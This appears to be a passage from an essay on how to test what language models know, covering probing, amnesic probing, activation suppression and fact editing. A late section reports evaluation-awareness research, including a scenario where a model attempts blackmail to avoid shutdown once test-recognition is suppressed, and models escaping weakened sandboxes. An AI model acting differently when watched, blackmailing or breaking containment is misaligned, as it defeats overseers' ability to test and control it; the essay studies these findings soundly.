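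The shortest-route model does not seem to have a comparable map. Using the same method, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7 per cent of its intersections to the 90 per cent standard. The 2024 study had used another method and identified the current intersection correctly in 91 per cent of cases, so the amount of information found depends partly on the method. The taxi experiments thus seem to contain both mistakes, since the shortest-route model planned excellent routes without a good map, while the other model failed tests of its map although it had one.

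### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

A follow-up study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), tested whether models can apply what they have learned to a new task. The researchers trained a model on 10 million simulated solar systems until it could predict the planets' next positions almost perfectly. Then they trained it further to predict the force between each planet and its sun, which by Newton's law is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them.

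The researchers searched for formulas that would fit the model's predictions of the force. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none made physical sense. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave Newton's law every time.

The model's ability to predict orbits therefore does not prove that it knows Newton's law, because orbits can be predicted without that law. Johannes Kepler worked out how to predict the planets' positions decades before Newton published it. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so Kepler's ellipses would have been enough for the task.

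The study is weaker evidence that the model contained nothing like Newton's law, because further training may not use information the model already contains. But the changing formulas suggest that the model relied on different rules of thumb for different data.

The researchers also trained Othello models further to predict the whole board. The models often got some squares wrong, but their mistaken boards frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real ones. They had recovered enough of the board to play legally, which was all the original task required. The theorem about short-sighted agents in the previous section gives reason to expect this when a task concerns only the next step.

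A model that groups situations by their legal moves may still know more about them. Beckmann and colleagues found that the random-walk taxi model represents intersections with the same legal turns similarly but can still tell them apart. The similarity even helps the model, because when it mistakes one intersection for another, a turn that is legal at one will often be legal at the other.

### Exams written for people

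These models learned only turns, positions or moves, but models that use ordinary language show a similar gap. Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4 puzzles about seating three people in three seats. It solved every puzzle in which the clues determined who sat where. But when two sets of clues allowed the same seating arrangements, it often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other.

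*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why exams work for people but may not work for machines. An exam can ask only a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a concept, but that is enough for people because they misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. Somebody who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will write every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will reveal the mistake.

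They make the argument precise as follows:

- An *interpretation* of a concept sorts every possible example or description of it into valid and invalid. Only one interpretation is correct.
- A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions that people can all answer correctly only if they have the correct interpretation.
- A machine has *potemkin understanding* if it answers every question in a keystone correctly but has the wrong interpretation. (The name comes from Potemkin villages, fake settlements that were all façade.)

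A keystone set of questions works equally well for machines and people if both can interpret a concept in the same ways. A machine that can misunderstand the concept in a way no person would may answer the keystone questions correctly and still get other questions wrong.

People choose exam questions to catch the mistakes that people make. An exam could also work for a chatbot whose misunderstandings were quite different from ours, provided that none of them led to a pass, but it would be surprising if the same questions caught very different mistakes. Long experience with students supports the conditional "if she did not understand this, she would fail", but it supports the same conditional about a chatbot only if the chatbot goes wrong in similar ways. This gives Adam, the sceptic in Cappelen and Dever's argument, a reason to treat right answers from people and from chatbots differently.

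Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for potemkin understanding, using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94 per cent of the time. But after giving a correct definition, they failed 40 per cent of the time both when asked to produce an example and when asked to edit one. They also misjudged whether something was an example about 27 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

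GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then filled a gap in such a poem with a word that did not rhyme and, when asked, correctly said that it did not. So GPT-4o had the information it needed to reject the word but did not use that information when choosing it. In a separate test, when GPT-4o had to judge an example it had written, it disagreed with its earlier answer about a third of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini did so less than 2 per cent of the time.

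People can also recite a definition without being able to use it, and the researchers accept that a single definition may not be enough to test understanding. They therefore checked whether models did better on further questions if they had also classified several examples correctly, and found only a modest difference. Their evidence that people would do better consists of examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make. Giving the same tasks to people who had defined the concepts correctly would be a better comparison, especially for the psychological biases, because those examples came from online posts and even experts might disagree about them.

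All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, so their failure rates don't show how models of late 2026 would perform. The argument about exams doesn't depend on the exact rates. A newer model that defines and applies all 32 concepts correctly will have passed a longer exam, but the tester will again have to ask what a machine could get wrong and still pass that exam.

### Facts learned in one direction

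Some failures depend on the direction in which a question is asked. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) invented people and facts about them, such as that Daphne Barrington directed a film called *A Journey Through Time*. Because the facts were fictitious, they could not have been in any model's earlier training data, and the researchers could control the order in which a model learned the name and the description. They trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on sentences that always put the name first or always put the description first.

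GPT-3 could supply the name from the description 97 per cent of the time when the training sentences put the description first, but hardly ever when they put the name first. In the latter case, it gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one. Neither rewording each sentence 30 times nor including other facts in both orders helped.

The pattern was similar for real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, 79 per cent of the time. The researchers then took the pairs it had got right and asked it to name the child of each parent. It succeeded with only 33 per cent of them, even though the researchers counted one correct answer in ten attempts as a success. They thought GPT-4's privacy training might explain part of this, so they also tested models without such training, which were also much better at naming the parent than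 the child.

GPT-4 has trouble retrieving a fact from its weights if it learned the fact as "A is B" and the question gives B and asks for A. The difficulty isn't with the logic, because GPT-4 easily infers that B is A when the prompt contains the sentence "A is B". A person learning German can have a similar retrieval problem when they can translate "Löffel" as "spoon" but can't think of the German word for a spoon.

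A tester who asked GPT-4 only for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son would therefore have wrongly concluded that it had no information about the relationship, and one who asked only for Tom Cruise's mother would have missed how little it could do with that information. Whether GPT-4 knew the fact is covered in a later section on fragmented knowledge.

Changing how a model learns can largely remove the problem. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compares Llama, which learns by predicting the next word, with GLM, which learns by filling in gaps in a text. After training on names followed by descriptions, GLM answered about 80 per cent of reversed questions correctly and Llama answered none. A new method of further training raised Llama's score by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models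 on ordinary text and on the same text with the word order reversed, keeping names intact. These models did far better on reversed questions than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computing.

Golovneva and colleagues also explain why more text alone doesn't solve the problem. Most facts are rare even on the entire internet, so many of them may appear in a model's training text in only one order. Conversely, a model that answers a reversed question may have been trained on the fact in both orders. The question about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son became a standard example after 2023, so a newer model may have learned the answer from discussions of the reversal curse. Newly invented facts are a much better test for current models.

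### Right answers that a model almost never gives

A model may also contain information that it hardly ever expresses. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three fairly small models roughly 1,700 questions each about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They collected 1,000 answers to each question from each model and added the correct answer if the model had not given it.

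They measure a model's knowledge by how well it ranks the answers. For each question, they take every pair of a right answer and a wrong one, and count how often the right one gets the higher score:

degree of knowledge = pairs with the right answer ranked higher / all pairs

The score can come from the model's visible behaviour, such as the probability it assigns to each answer, or to "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. It can also come from its internal activations, which the researchers used to train a simple classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones. They trained the classifier on other questions, so it could not have learned the tested facts itself.

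The internal score was better than every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question, by 40 per cent on average. The gap was 57 per cent for Google's Gemma and 14 per cent for Meta's Llama. For 7 per cent of questions, none of the 1,000 answers was right and the model gave the right answer a probability below 1 per cent, yet the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one.

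One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58, and Gemma answered "BMW" about three quarters of the time. It occasionally answered "Volvo" but never gave the full answer, "Volvo Buses". The classifier ranked "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" above all four wrong answers. A random ranking would do that once in 15 times, so a perfect score on one question may be luck, but luck could not explain a consistent advantage across 1,700 questions.

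It is less clear that the model *knows* the answers that only the classifier can pick out. The model hardly ever uses this information to answer, so it barely meets Stalnaker's condition for knowing. The classifier is added from outside, like the planning program for the go-kart that only recorded data, but it is very simple, which suggests that the information was almost usable already.

Some of the hidden information also appears when the model is asked an easier question. Asking a model whether a proposed answer was true gave a better ranking of answers than measuring how likely the model was to produce them. People likewise recognise names they could not recall. This did not work in the Volvo case, where Gemma gave both the correct answer, "Volvo Buses", and the wrong answer, "BMW Group", a 98 per cent chance of being correct.

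### Combining hard and easy tests

Making a test harder usually makes a pass more informative and a failure less so. Suppose 60 out of 100 models with a good map of Manhattan would pass a demanding detour test, compared with 1 out of 100 models without one. If a model is equally likely to have a good map or not, a pass raises the probability that it has one to about 98 per cent, but a failure lowers it only to about 29 per cent. Now suppose 99 out of 100 models with a good map and 95 out of 100 without one would pass an easy test of predicting legal turns. A pass then leaves the probability of a good map almost unchanged, but a failure lowers it to about 17 per cent.

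The tester can make it harder to pass without knowing p by using detours, invented facts, new applications of a definition, and pairs of questions that look alike but have different answers. The tester should also make everything except p as easy as possible, so that a system that knows p doesn't fail for some other reason. That means asking in both directions, offering answers to choose from, and keeping the task close to the conditions of training.

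A useful control is to put p in the prompt. If the model then succeeds, as GPT-4 did with reversed facts, it could do the rest of the task, and its original failure had something to do with p. If it still fails, the original failure is not evidence that it lacked p. GPT-4o's failure with the rhyme scheme was probably of this second kind, because it had just stated the definition.

These methods help little with a model trained to conceal a fact, because it may fail the easy tests as well as the hard ones. Testers can also exclude only the shortcuts that somebody has thought of. For example, watching the shortest-route model plan its routes would not have shown how it would react to a single wrong turn.

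## Experiments that suppress information inside a running model

A tester can try to suppress a fact in a language model, such as "Paris is in France", by changing the model's activations while it processes a prompt. The weights stay the same, so the change ends with the run, and the tester can run the same prompt with and without it. It is hard to find the activations that carry the information and change only those, because a fact can't be deleted from a model like an entry from a file.

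### Why reading a network is not enough

Each layer of a model computes a long list of activations for every word in a prompt. To test whether a list contains some piece of information, such as whether the word is a noun, researchers often train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict that information from the list. The classifiers that located the taxi in Manhattan and ranked right answers above wrong ones were both probes.

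A successful probe shows that someone could extract the information from the activations, but the model might never use it. For example, a probe could reconstruct the course from the hard drive of Flint's data-recording go-kart, although the kart doesn't use the recorded data to steer.

A probe can predict a property from a neural network's internal state even if the network does not use that property. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) describes work by Hewitt and Liang in which probes did well even at predicting meaningless labels. Each word had a fixed label, so the probe only had to recognise the word and learn its label. Ravichander and colleagues found that models encode properties of language that their task does not require.

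Millière and Buckner also warn that decoding of this kind shows only a correlation. They contrast it with an experiment in which researchers erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations. The model then became worse at matching verbs to their subjects, which is much better evidence that it was using the information.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar and colleagues turned this sort of erasure into a general method. They applied it to BERT, a 2018 Google language model that fills in missing words, to find out which grammatical information it uses to predict a word.

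The method starts with a probe that gives each list of activations *h* a score, by multiplying every activation by a weight and adding up the results. The probe's weights form a list of their own, *w*, which picks out a direction in the space of possible activations. The score is written w · h. To remove what the probe relies on, one subtracts the part of *h* that lies along *w*:

h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

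For example, if *h* is (3, 1) and *w* is (1, 1), the score is 4. Subtracting 2 × (1, 1) leaves (1, −1), which has a score of 0. Every other list also gets a score of 0, so the probe can no longer distinguish nouns from verbs. The part of each list at right angles to *w* stays the same.

A probe that distinguishes 12 parts of speech has 12 such directions, which make up a matrix W. A projection P removes them all at once, so WPh = 0 for every h. But the activations may carry the same information along other directions. The researchers therefore train a new probe on what is left, remove its directions, and repeat. They stop when a new probe does at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.

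Deleting a property this way can remove many directions from the activations, so the experiment includes two controls. The first removes the same number of directions at random. The second gives the deleted property back as an explicit label attached to the activations, and retrains the last step of the model to use it. If word prediction recovers, losing that property is enough to explain why it got worse.

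These are the results when BERT could see the word it had to predict:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Words right, nothing removed | Words right, random directions removed | Words right, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76% | 94% | 12% | 7% |
| Part of speech (45 types) | 90% | 94% | 56% | 12% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92% | 94% | 90% | 62% |
| Type of name | 94% | 94% | 93% | 83% |
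| Start of a phrase | 85% | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% | 94% | 94% | 94% |

Across the six properties, how well a probe could read a property barely correlated with how much removing it hurt BERT's performance. Six is a small number for a correlation, but the two results about phrases support the same conclusion on their own. A probe could tell where phrases begin and end, yet removing this information did no harm.

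Elazar and colleagues conclude that grammatical relations, parts of speech and types of name are all important for predicting words. The evidence for grammatical relations is weaker than it appears from the fall in accuracy from 94 to 7 per cent. BERT's lists have only 768 activations, and the procedure removed 738 directions. Removing 738 random directions lowered accuracy almost as much. When the researchers restored the grammatical relations, accuracy rose only to 74 per cent, so the procedure had also destroyed other information. The evidence is much clearer for the 12 parts of speech. The random control lowered accuracy by about 4 points, removing the parts of speech lowered it by 32, and restoring them recovered all the lost accuracy.

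BERT's usual task is harder, because the word is hidden and BERT has to infer it from the context. BERT got 57 per cent of words right on this task. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech reduced this to 33 per cent, while removing random directions reduced it only to 55 per cent. Removing information about grammatical relations left BERT at 4.7 per cent, but so did the control, so this comparison doesn't show whether BERT uses that information.

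Removing part-of-speech information reduced BERT's accuracy on hidden determiners, such as "the", from 82 to 17 per cent, but its accuracy on nouns fell only from 43 to 34 per cent. In some sentences BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". Before the removal, it replaced 200 of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks with a noun or verb, compared with 3,982 afterwards. General damage would be unlikely to produce such a specific pattern of errors, which is what one would expect from a system that has lost the information about what kind of word belongs there.

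The researchers removed the phrase boundaries at the end of the network, where BERT might already have finished using them. Deleting the entry for Mill Bridge after the delivery program has planned its route would make no difference either. When the researchers removed the boundaries from earlier layers and hid the word, they found some effect, mostly in the middle layers. If a removal does no harm, a tester can conclude only that the model did not need the information from that point on.

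The method also removes only what a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of activations, can find. Information about the property in a more complicated form may survive, and other information correlated with the property may be lost. Elazar and colleagues therefore call the result an approximation to removing the property itself.

### The state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised the ending of a similar sentence it saw in training.

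To find out, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, built a second network that imitates the model using 30 million "features". They did this because a single artificial neuron usually takes part in many unrelated things. Each feature is active only occasionally, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas. They traced which features influenced which to diagram how the imitation reached "Austin", then tested the diagram by changing the corresponding activations in the original model.

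Inhibiting the features for Dallas weakened the Texas features but hardly changed the features for saying a capital, and the model named the capital of another state. Inhibiting the features for saying a capital made the model complete the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

The researchers found the features for California by giving the model the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones in the original sentence about Dallas, the model answered "Sacramento".

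We would not expect this from a model that had only memorised the sentence. The swap is good evidence that the model represents a state on the way to its answer and then finds that state's capital. It tells us less about whether the model knows that Dallas is in Texas, because the swap happens after the model has got from Dallas to Texas and leaves the weights used for that step unchanged.

The evidence for that first step is that the Texas features weakened when the researchers inhibited the Dallas features. This shows that "Dallas" makes the model represent Texas in this sentence. However, a loose association between the two would have the same effect, and that is less than knowing that Dallas is *in* Texas. A tester could check for that knowledge with other questions, such as whether someone driving from Dallas to Houston has to leave the state.

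The swap also does not establish the conditional "if the model did not have the information that Dallas is in Texas, it could not say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route. If Texas had only been removed, the shortcut might have been enough to produce "Austin", but the swap also put California in its place, which could have overridden the shortcut. Even the inhibition went further than removal, because the researchers set the features to a negative multiple of their normal values, which may change the model more than simply removing the information would.

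The researchers acknowledge that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are cases where it worked. So the Dallas experiment shows that a model can reason this way, but not how often models do.

### Suppressing what a model is ready to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues looked for the concepts a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it ever does. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025.

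They measured how a small change to the activations at one layer affects the activations at the last layer, for the same word of the text and every later one, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

J = average of (change in final activations / change in activations at this layer)

The model's last step turns activations into scores for possible next words. Combining J with this step gives one direction for each word in the vocabulary. Pushing the activations along the "spider" direction makes the model, on average, more likely to say "spider" now or later. The researchers use the term "J-space" for what these directions capture. About 25 of the directions are noticeably active at once, and together they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations.

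Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but its direction is active in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced that direction with the one for "ant", the answer became "6". They tested 50 such two-step questions, each time swapping in a random alternative of the same kind. The answer changed to match the alternative in 70 per cent of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and for the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

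Swapping the "spider" direction for "ant" took effect earlier in the network than swapping "8" for "6" directly, by about 17 per cent of the network's depth. This suggests that the model represented the animal before it computed the number of legs. If the "spider" direction had already contained some of "8", so that swapping in "ant" also introduced some of "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

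Such a swap is also much more selective than the removals from BERT, since it changes two directions and leaves everything at right angles to them unchanged. The same swap of France for China could make the model give China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. Across 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. Most failures occurred where the original direction was only weakly active, as it was with numbers. The model may do small sums in some other way, or the representation of a number it uses in calculation may not match the direction for saying that number.

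Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the J-space as a whole. At each word, they removed the ten most active directions across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. They measured the effect on 14 tasks, using bands of three different widths.

Even with the widest band, the model remained almost as good as before at answering multiple-choice exam questions, finding the odd one out, picking out an answer from a passage, and judging whether a text is positive or negative or whether a sentence is grammatical. Its accuracy fell close to zero on questions like the one about the spider. It also fell well below an unmodified Haiku 4.5 at decoding a simple cipher, completing analogies, summarising, translating, writing sonnets and answering trivia questions. It did far better on school mathematics problems when it could write out its working than when it had to answer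 directly. The researchers suggest that the written working then holds the intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise carry.

How much a model depends on a suppressed representation varies with the question, even when the subject matter is similar. The trivia questions and the multiple-choice exam both call for facts, but only the trivia questions require the model to produce the answer without options to choose from. A tester who used only multiple choice would conclude that the suppressed information didn't matter.

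In one experiment, the researchers gave the model passages in a language that the text never named, and replaced the model's direction for that language with the direction for another. With "French" swapped in for a Spanish passage, the model identified the passage as French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. The pattern was the same across eight passages.

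This result does not refute the conditional "if the model did not have the information that the passage is in Spanish, it could not continue it in Spanish", because the model still had that information. The experiment overwrote one representation of it, which the model uses to name the language and to reason about it, but left intact whatever the model uses to write the next word.

A concept is also less than a proposition, which connects concepts to each other. Gurnee and colleagues note that their readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" lists three concepts without showing how the model connects them. Suppressing "Texas" likewise removes the whole concept, along with everything the model might do with it. To remove only the fact that Dallas is in Texas, a tester would probably have to change the model's weights.

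### Information that comes back

A neural network can have backups, as the delivery program did. If researchers remove information from one layer, later layers may reconstruct it from what remains within the same run. Elazar and colleagues measured this by removing part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT and training new probes on the layers after it. When BERT could see the word, removing the information from one of the first seven layers reduced the later probes' accuracy by only 6 to 13 percentage points. Removing it from a higher layer reduced their accuracy by 17 to 46 points.

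This recovery is not surprising when the word is visible, because BERT still encodes that the word is "table" and can use that to recover that it is probably a noun. When the word was hidden, less of the information removed from early layers was recovered. After removal from the second layer, probes on later layers were right only 33 to 42 per cent of the time, hardly better than always guessing the most common label.

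Gurnee and colleagues measured how much this repair can distort a result. For 90 two-step questions, they built a representation of the unstated middle step without using the J-space, by averaging activations from many prompts that imply that step. They then split the representation into the parts inside and outside the J-space. Swapping the inside part changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials, while swapping the outside part changed it in 28 per cent, so the outside part also appeared to contribute substantially on its own.

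To check, they repeated the second swap while holding the J-space directions for the concept at their values from an ordinary run. The rate fell from 28 to 6 per cent, so more than three quarters of the apparent effect had come from later layers reading the altered part and writing the new concept into the J-space. In a similar experiment on naming things, holding the directions fixed reduced the effect of the other part from 5 per cent to zero.

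After removing information, a tester can use clamping in the same way to stop it from returning. The tester should clamp as little as possible, because the model still has to compute an answer.

Disabling the parts of a model that pass information on can reveal as much as removing the information itself. In a language model, "attention heads" carry information from earlier words to later ones. Gurnee and colleagues planted concepts such as "lightning" in a model's activations and asked the model what it noticed. It named the planted concept 54 per cent of the time. They then switched off the 1 per cent of heads in the middle layers that seemed best suited to carrying J-space content, and the rate fell to 9 per cent. Switching off equal numbers of random heads in the same layers did no harm, so losing that many heads does not in itself explain the drop.

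### Whether a model knows it is being tested

Developers have a practical reason to run such experiments. Before releasing a model, they test it in invented situations to see whether it will do something harmful. If the model detects that a situation is invented, it may behave better than it would in real use. Here the proposition p is "this is a test", and the capacity is behaving differently in tests than in real use.

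The second premise seems to hold here. If nothing in a model's activations differed between tests and real use, its behaviour could not differ systematically either, by the same reasoning as in Moses's proof. But the difference in activations could be very crude. A model might respond to odd email addresses, which happen to be common in tests, without representing anything like "this is a test".

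A model that assumes every dramatic situation is a test will correctly identify the dramatic tests developers give it, but it will also mistake a real user's serious trouble for a test. To find out whether a model can tell the two apart, the tester has to compare tests with real conversations. Anthropic's June 2026 account of Claude Sonnet 5 reported that the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish them. Sonnet 5 also says significantly more often than earlier models did that it is being tested.

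One of the clearest suppression experiments uses a scenario in which Sonnet 4.5 works as an assistant with access to a company's email. It discovers that an executive is having an affair, and that the same executive plans to shut it down that day. The model could try blackmail. In their study of the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues saw "fake" and "fictional" become active early in the prompt. They suppressed these directions and those for related words, such as "simulation", "scenario" and "mock", and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each:

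| | Nothing suppressed | "Test" words suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the model says it is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Runs in which the model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

If the suppression made no difference and the runs were independent, the chance that all 13 blackmail attempts would occur in the runs with suppression is about 1 in 10,000. So recognising the test probably helped keep the model from blackmail. But the model still refused in 93 per cent of the runs with suppression, usually on the ground that blackmail is wrong, so recognising the test was not the main reason it refused.

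It is less certain that the model behaved differently *because it lacked the information* that this was a test. Words such as "fictional", "experiment" and "scenario" have many uses, and suppressing them may have disturbed other parts of its reasoning. The model also treated the shutdown threat as real instead of becoming neutral about it, so it was acting on a false belief, like the go-kart facing the wrong turn.

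Anthropic has run similar experiments on models before release and described them in system cards, the documents that developers publish about a new model's tests. It has done so since at least the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. Anthropic usually finds a direction that separates activations about being tested from other activations, and pushes the model's activations against it throughout a run. It then compares the model's behavior with and without the push.

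Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic found modest increases in some kinds of bad behaviour by that model, especially in going along with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever had set it up. Other measures changed little. Anthropic offered two explanations. The model might help with misuse more readily in real life than in tests, or checking whether it is being tested might be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would also do this in real life and be just as careful. Mowshowitz thinks it should not be hard to find out which is right, for example by looking at whether the same representations become active when real users attempt misuse.

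He also notes that pushing against the direction made Opus 4.6 say less often that it was being tested but had much less effect on its unspoken awareness. If the model still had the information, as the delivery program did while its log was intact, the small changes in conduct underestimate how much the information affected what the model did.

*Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a version of the experiment that suppresses three directions, for awareness of being tested, sensitivity to being monitored, and pretending to be well behaved. Suppressing them made the model more cooperative with misuse, as before, but had little effect on deception, seeking power or protecting itself. Even then, the model behaved badly less often than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did with nothing suppressed. Suppressing the same three directions in Claude Opus 4.7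 had a slightly larger effect on deception and on leaving out important information, though Anthropic still called the effect modest.

These results are fairly reassuring about the models concerned, but only if the suppression worked. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists, as one limitation of its assessment, the possibility that awareness of being tested is more common than the company believes.

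*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2, released in November, and its more restricted twin Fable 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The company also put Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Most of the tasks were impossible without escaping it. Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5.

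A model could produce these figures because it had become better behaved or because it had become better at recognising a weakened sandbox as a test. To help separate these explanations, a tester could run the same scenarios while suppressing the model's representations of being tested, as long as the tester checks that the model has lost the information and hasn't merely stopped mentioning it.

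## Models trained or edited to have or lack a fact

The best support for "without knowing p, the model could not do A" would come from comparing two models that differ only in whether they know p. Suppressing activations doesn't produce such a pair, because the weights still contain the fact and the effect ends with the run. Researchers have therefore tried changing the weights or changing what a model learns during training. Some methods replace p with a falsehood, which is quite different from lacking p. Methods that delete p, leave it out of training, or add it to a model that never had it come closer to producing such a pair.

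### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, changed individual facts in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, two freely available language models with about 1.5 billion and 6 billion weights. In the example on their project website, they edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

The researchers first had to find where a model looks up a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then ran it again with the activations for "Space Needle" scrambled, which made "Seattle" less likely. They repeated the scrambled run while restoring the original activations at one point in the network. Over 1,000 facts, scrambling lowered the probability of the right word by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, raised it by 8.7 points.

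Much of this effect came from a part of each layer that multiplies one list of numbers, the key, by a matrix of weights W to get another list, the value. Meng and colleagues supposed that the key identifies the subject and the value carries what the model has learned about it. Their edit has three steps:

1. Average the key that the model computes at the end of "Eiffel Tower" over 50 random lead-ins. Call this k\*.
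2. Search for a value, v\*, that makes the model name Rome as the tower's location but hardly changes what kind of thing it takes the tower to be.
3. Change W so that k\* produces v\*:

new W = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Multiplying the new W by k\* gives Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*) = v\*. The update uses C, which describes how keys vary in ordinary text, to disturb other facts as little as possible. If we ignore C and give every key a length of 1, a subject whose key is at right angles to k\* keeps its old value, while one whose key has a dot product of 0.6 with k\* receives 60 per cent of the change. An edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome could therefore also shift the Louvre towards Rome.

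The researchers tested the method on 7,500 invented facts in GPT-2 XL and 2,000 in GPT-J:

| | GPT-2 XL before | GPT-2 XL after | GPT-J before | GPT-J after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answer more probable than the true one | 22% | 100% | 16% | 100% |
| The same, with the question reworded | 25% | 96% | 19% | 99% |
| True answer still more probable for similar subjects | 78% | 75% | 83% | 79% |

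The effect of ordinary further training on the false facts also carried over to reworded prompts, but afterwards GPT-J gave the true answer a higher probability than the false one for only 10 per cent of similar subjects.

After the edit, GPT-J described a journey from Berlin to the Eiffel Tower as a journey to Rome, and suggested Roman sights nearby. Meng and colleagues argue that knowing a fact differs from just saying it because knowledge carries over to new wordings and contexts, and changing it leaves other facts unchanged.

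Budding uses the experiment to argue that language models can have tacit knowledge, as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it. A model could answer every question about the tower's location using one internal state, or it could memorise a separate answer to each question. The two models might behave identically until someone intervenes. Changing the shared state would change every answer, while changing a memorised answer would change only that one. When Meng and colleagues edited a single statement, the answers to reworded prompts also changed, which Budding counts as preliminary evidence for a shared state. If she is right, a tester who wants to remove the fact needs to find only that state, rather than every memorised answer.

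### How far an edit reaches

*But is it really in Rome?*, a later examination of the method, found that the edited model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome only when the prompt contains the words "Eiffel Tower". A prompt about a famous sight in Rome still led the model to the Colosseum, and the model still placed the tower in Paris when the prompt started from Paris. Another edit made the French actress Danielle Darrieux a native speaker of English, but the model went back to French when the prompt described her by one of her films. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that their edits work in only one direction, much as GPT-3 could often use a fact only in the order in which it had learned it.

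The edited model therefore still has the information that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. It gives one location or the other depending on the wording. If it can plan an afternoon of sightseeing in Paris that includes the tower, that success doesn't show that the task can be done without the information.

Changing one fact ought to change others. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a test of this from 5,000 edits. For example, after an edit that gives the musician Prince a new brother, four kinds of question check whether the model:

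- also makes Prince the brother's sibling;
- can name the profession of Prince's sibling;
- can name the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince;
- gives the same answer for "Prince Roger Nelson".

Two more tests check that the edited model still gives Prince the same mother and other siblings. Cohen and colleagues tried three editing methods on five models, and the edited models often failed these tests. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. *RIPPLECOT*, a 2024 paper on improving such results, notes that edited models do worse as more steps of reasoning separate the question from the edit.

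Not all of these failures show that an edit is shallow. A model may have learned from separate texts that Lionel Messi played for Paris Saint-Germain and that he lived in Paris. If an edit changes only his team, the model still has the fact that he lived in Paris, and someone could infer the old team from it. In the counterfactual test, this unedited consequence is a backup source for the fact that was edited.

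Later studies have also questioned whether the basic edit works as well as the early figures suggest. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, note that the usual tests fed a model the correct answer word by word as it responded and cut off its output at the right length. Without this help, six methods corrected an average of 38.5 per cent of Llama-2-7b-chat's wrong answers, compared with about 96 per cent in earlier reports. After 1,000 edits in a row, success fell to about 10 per cent.

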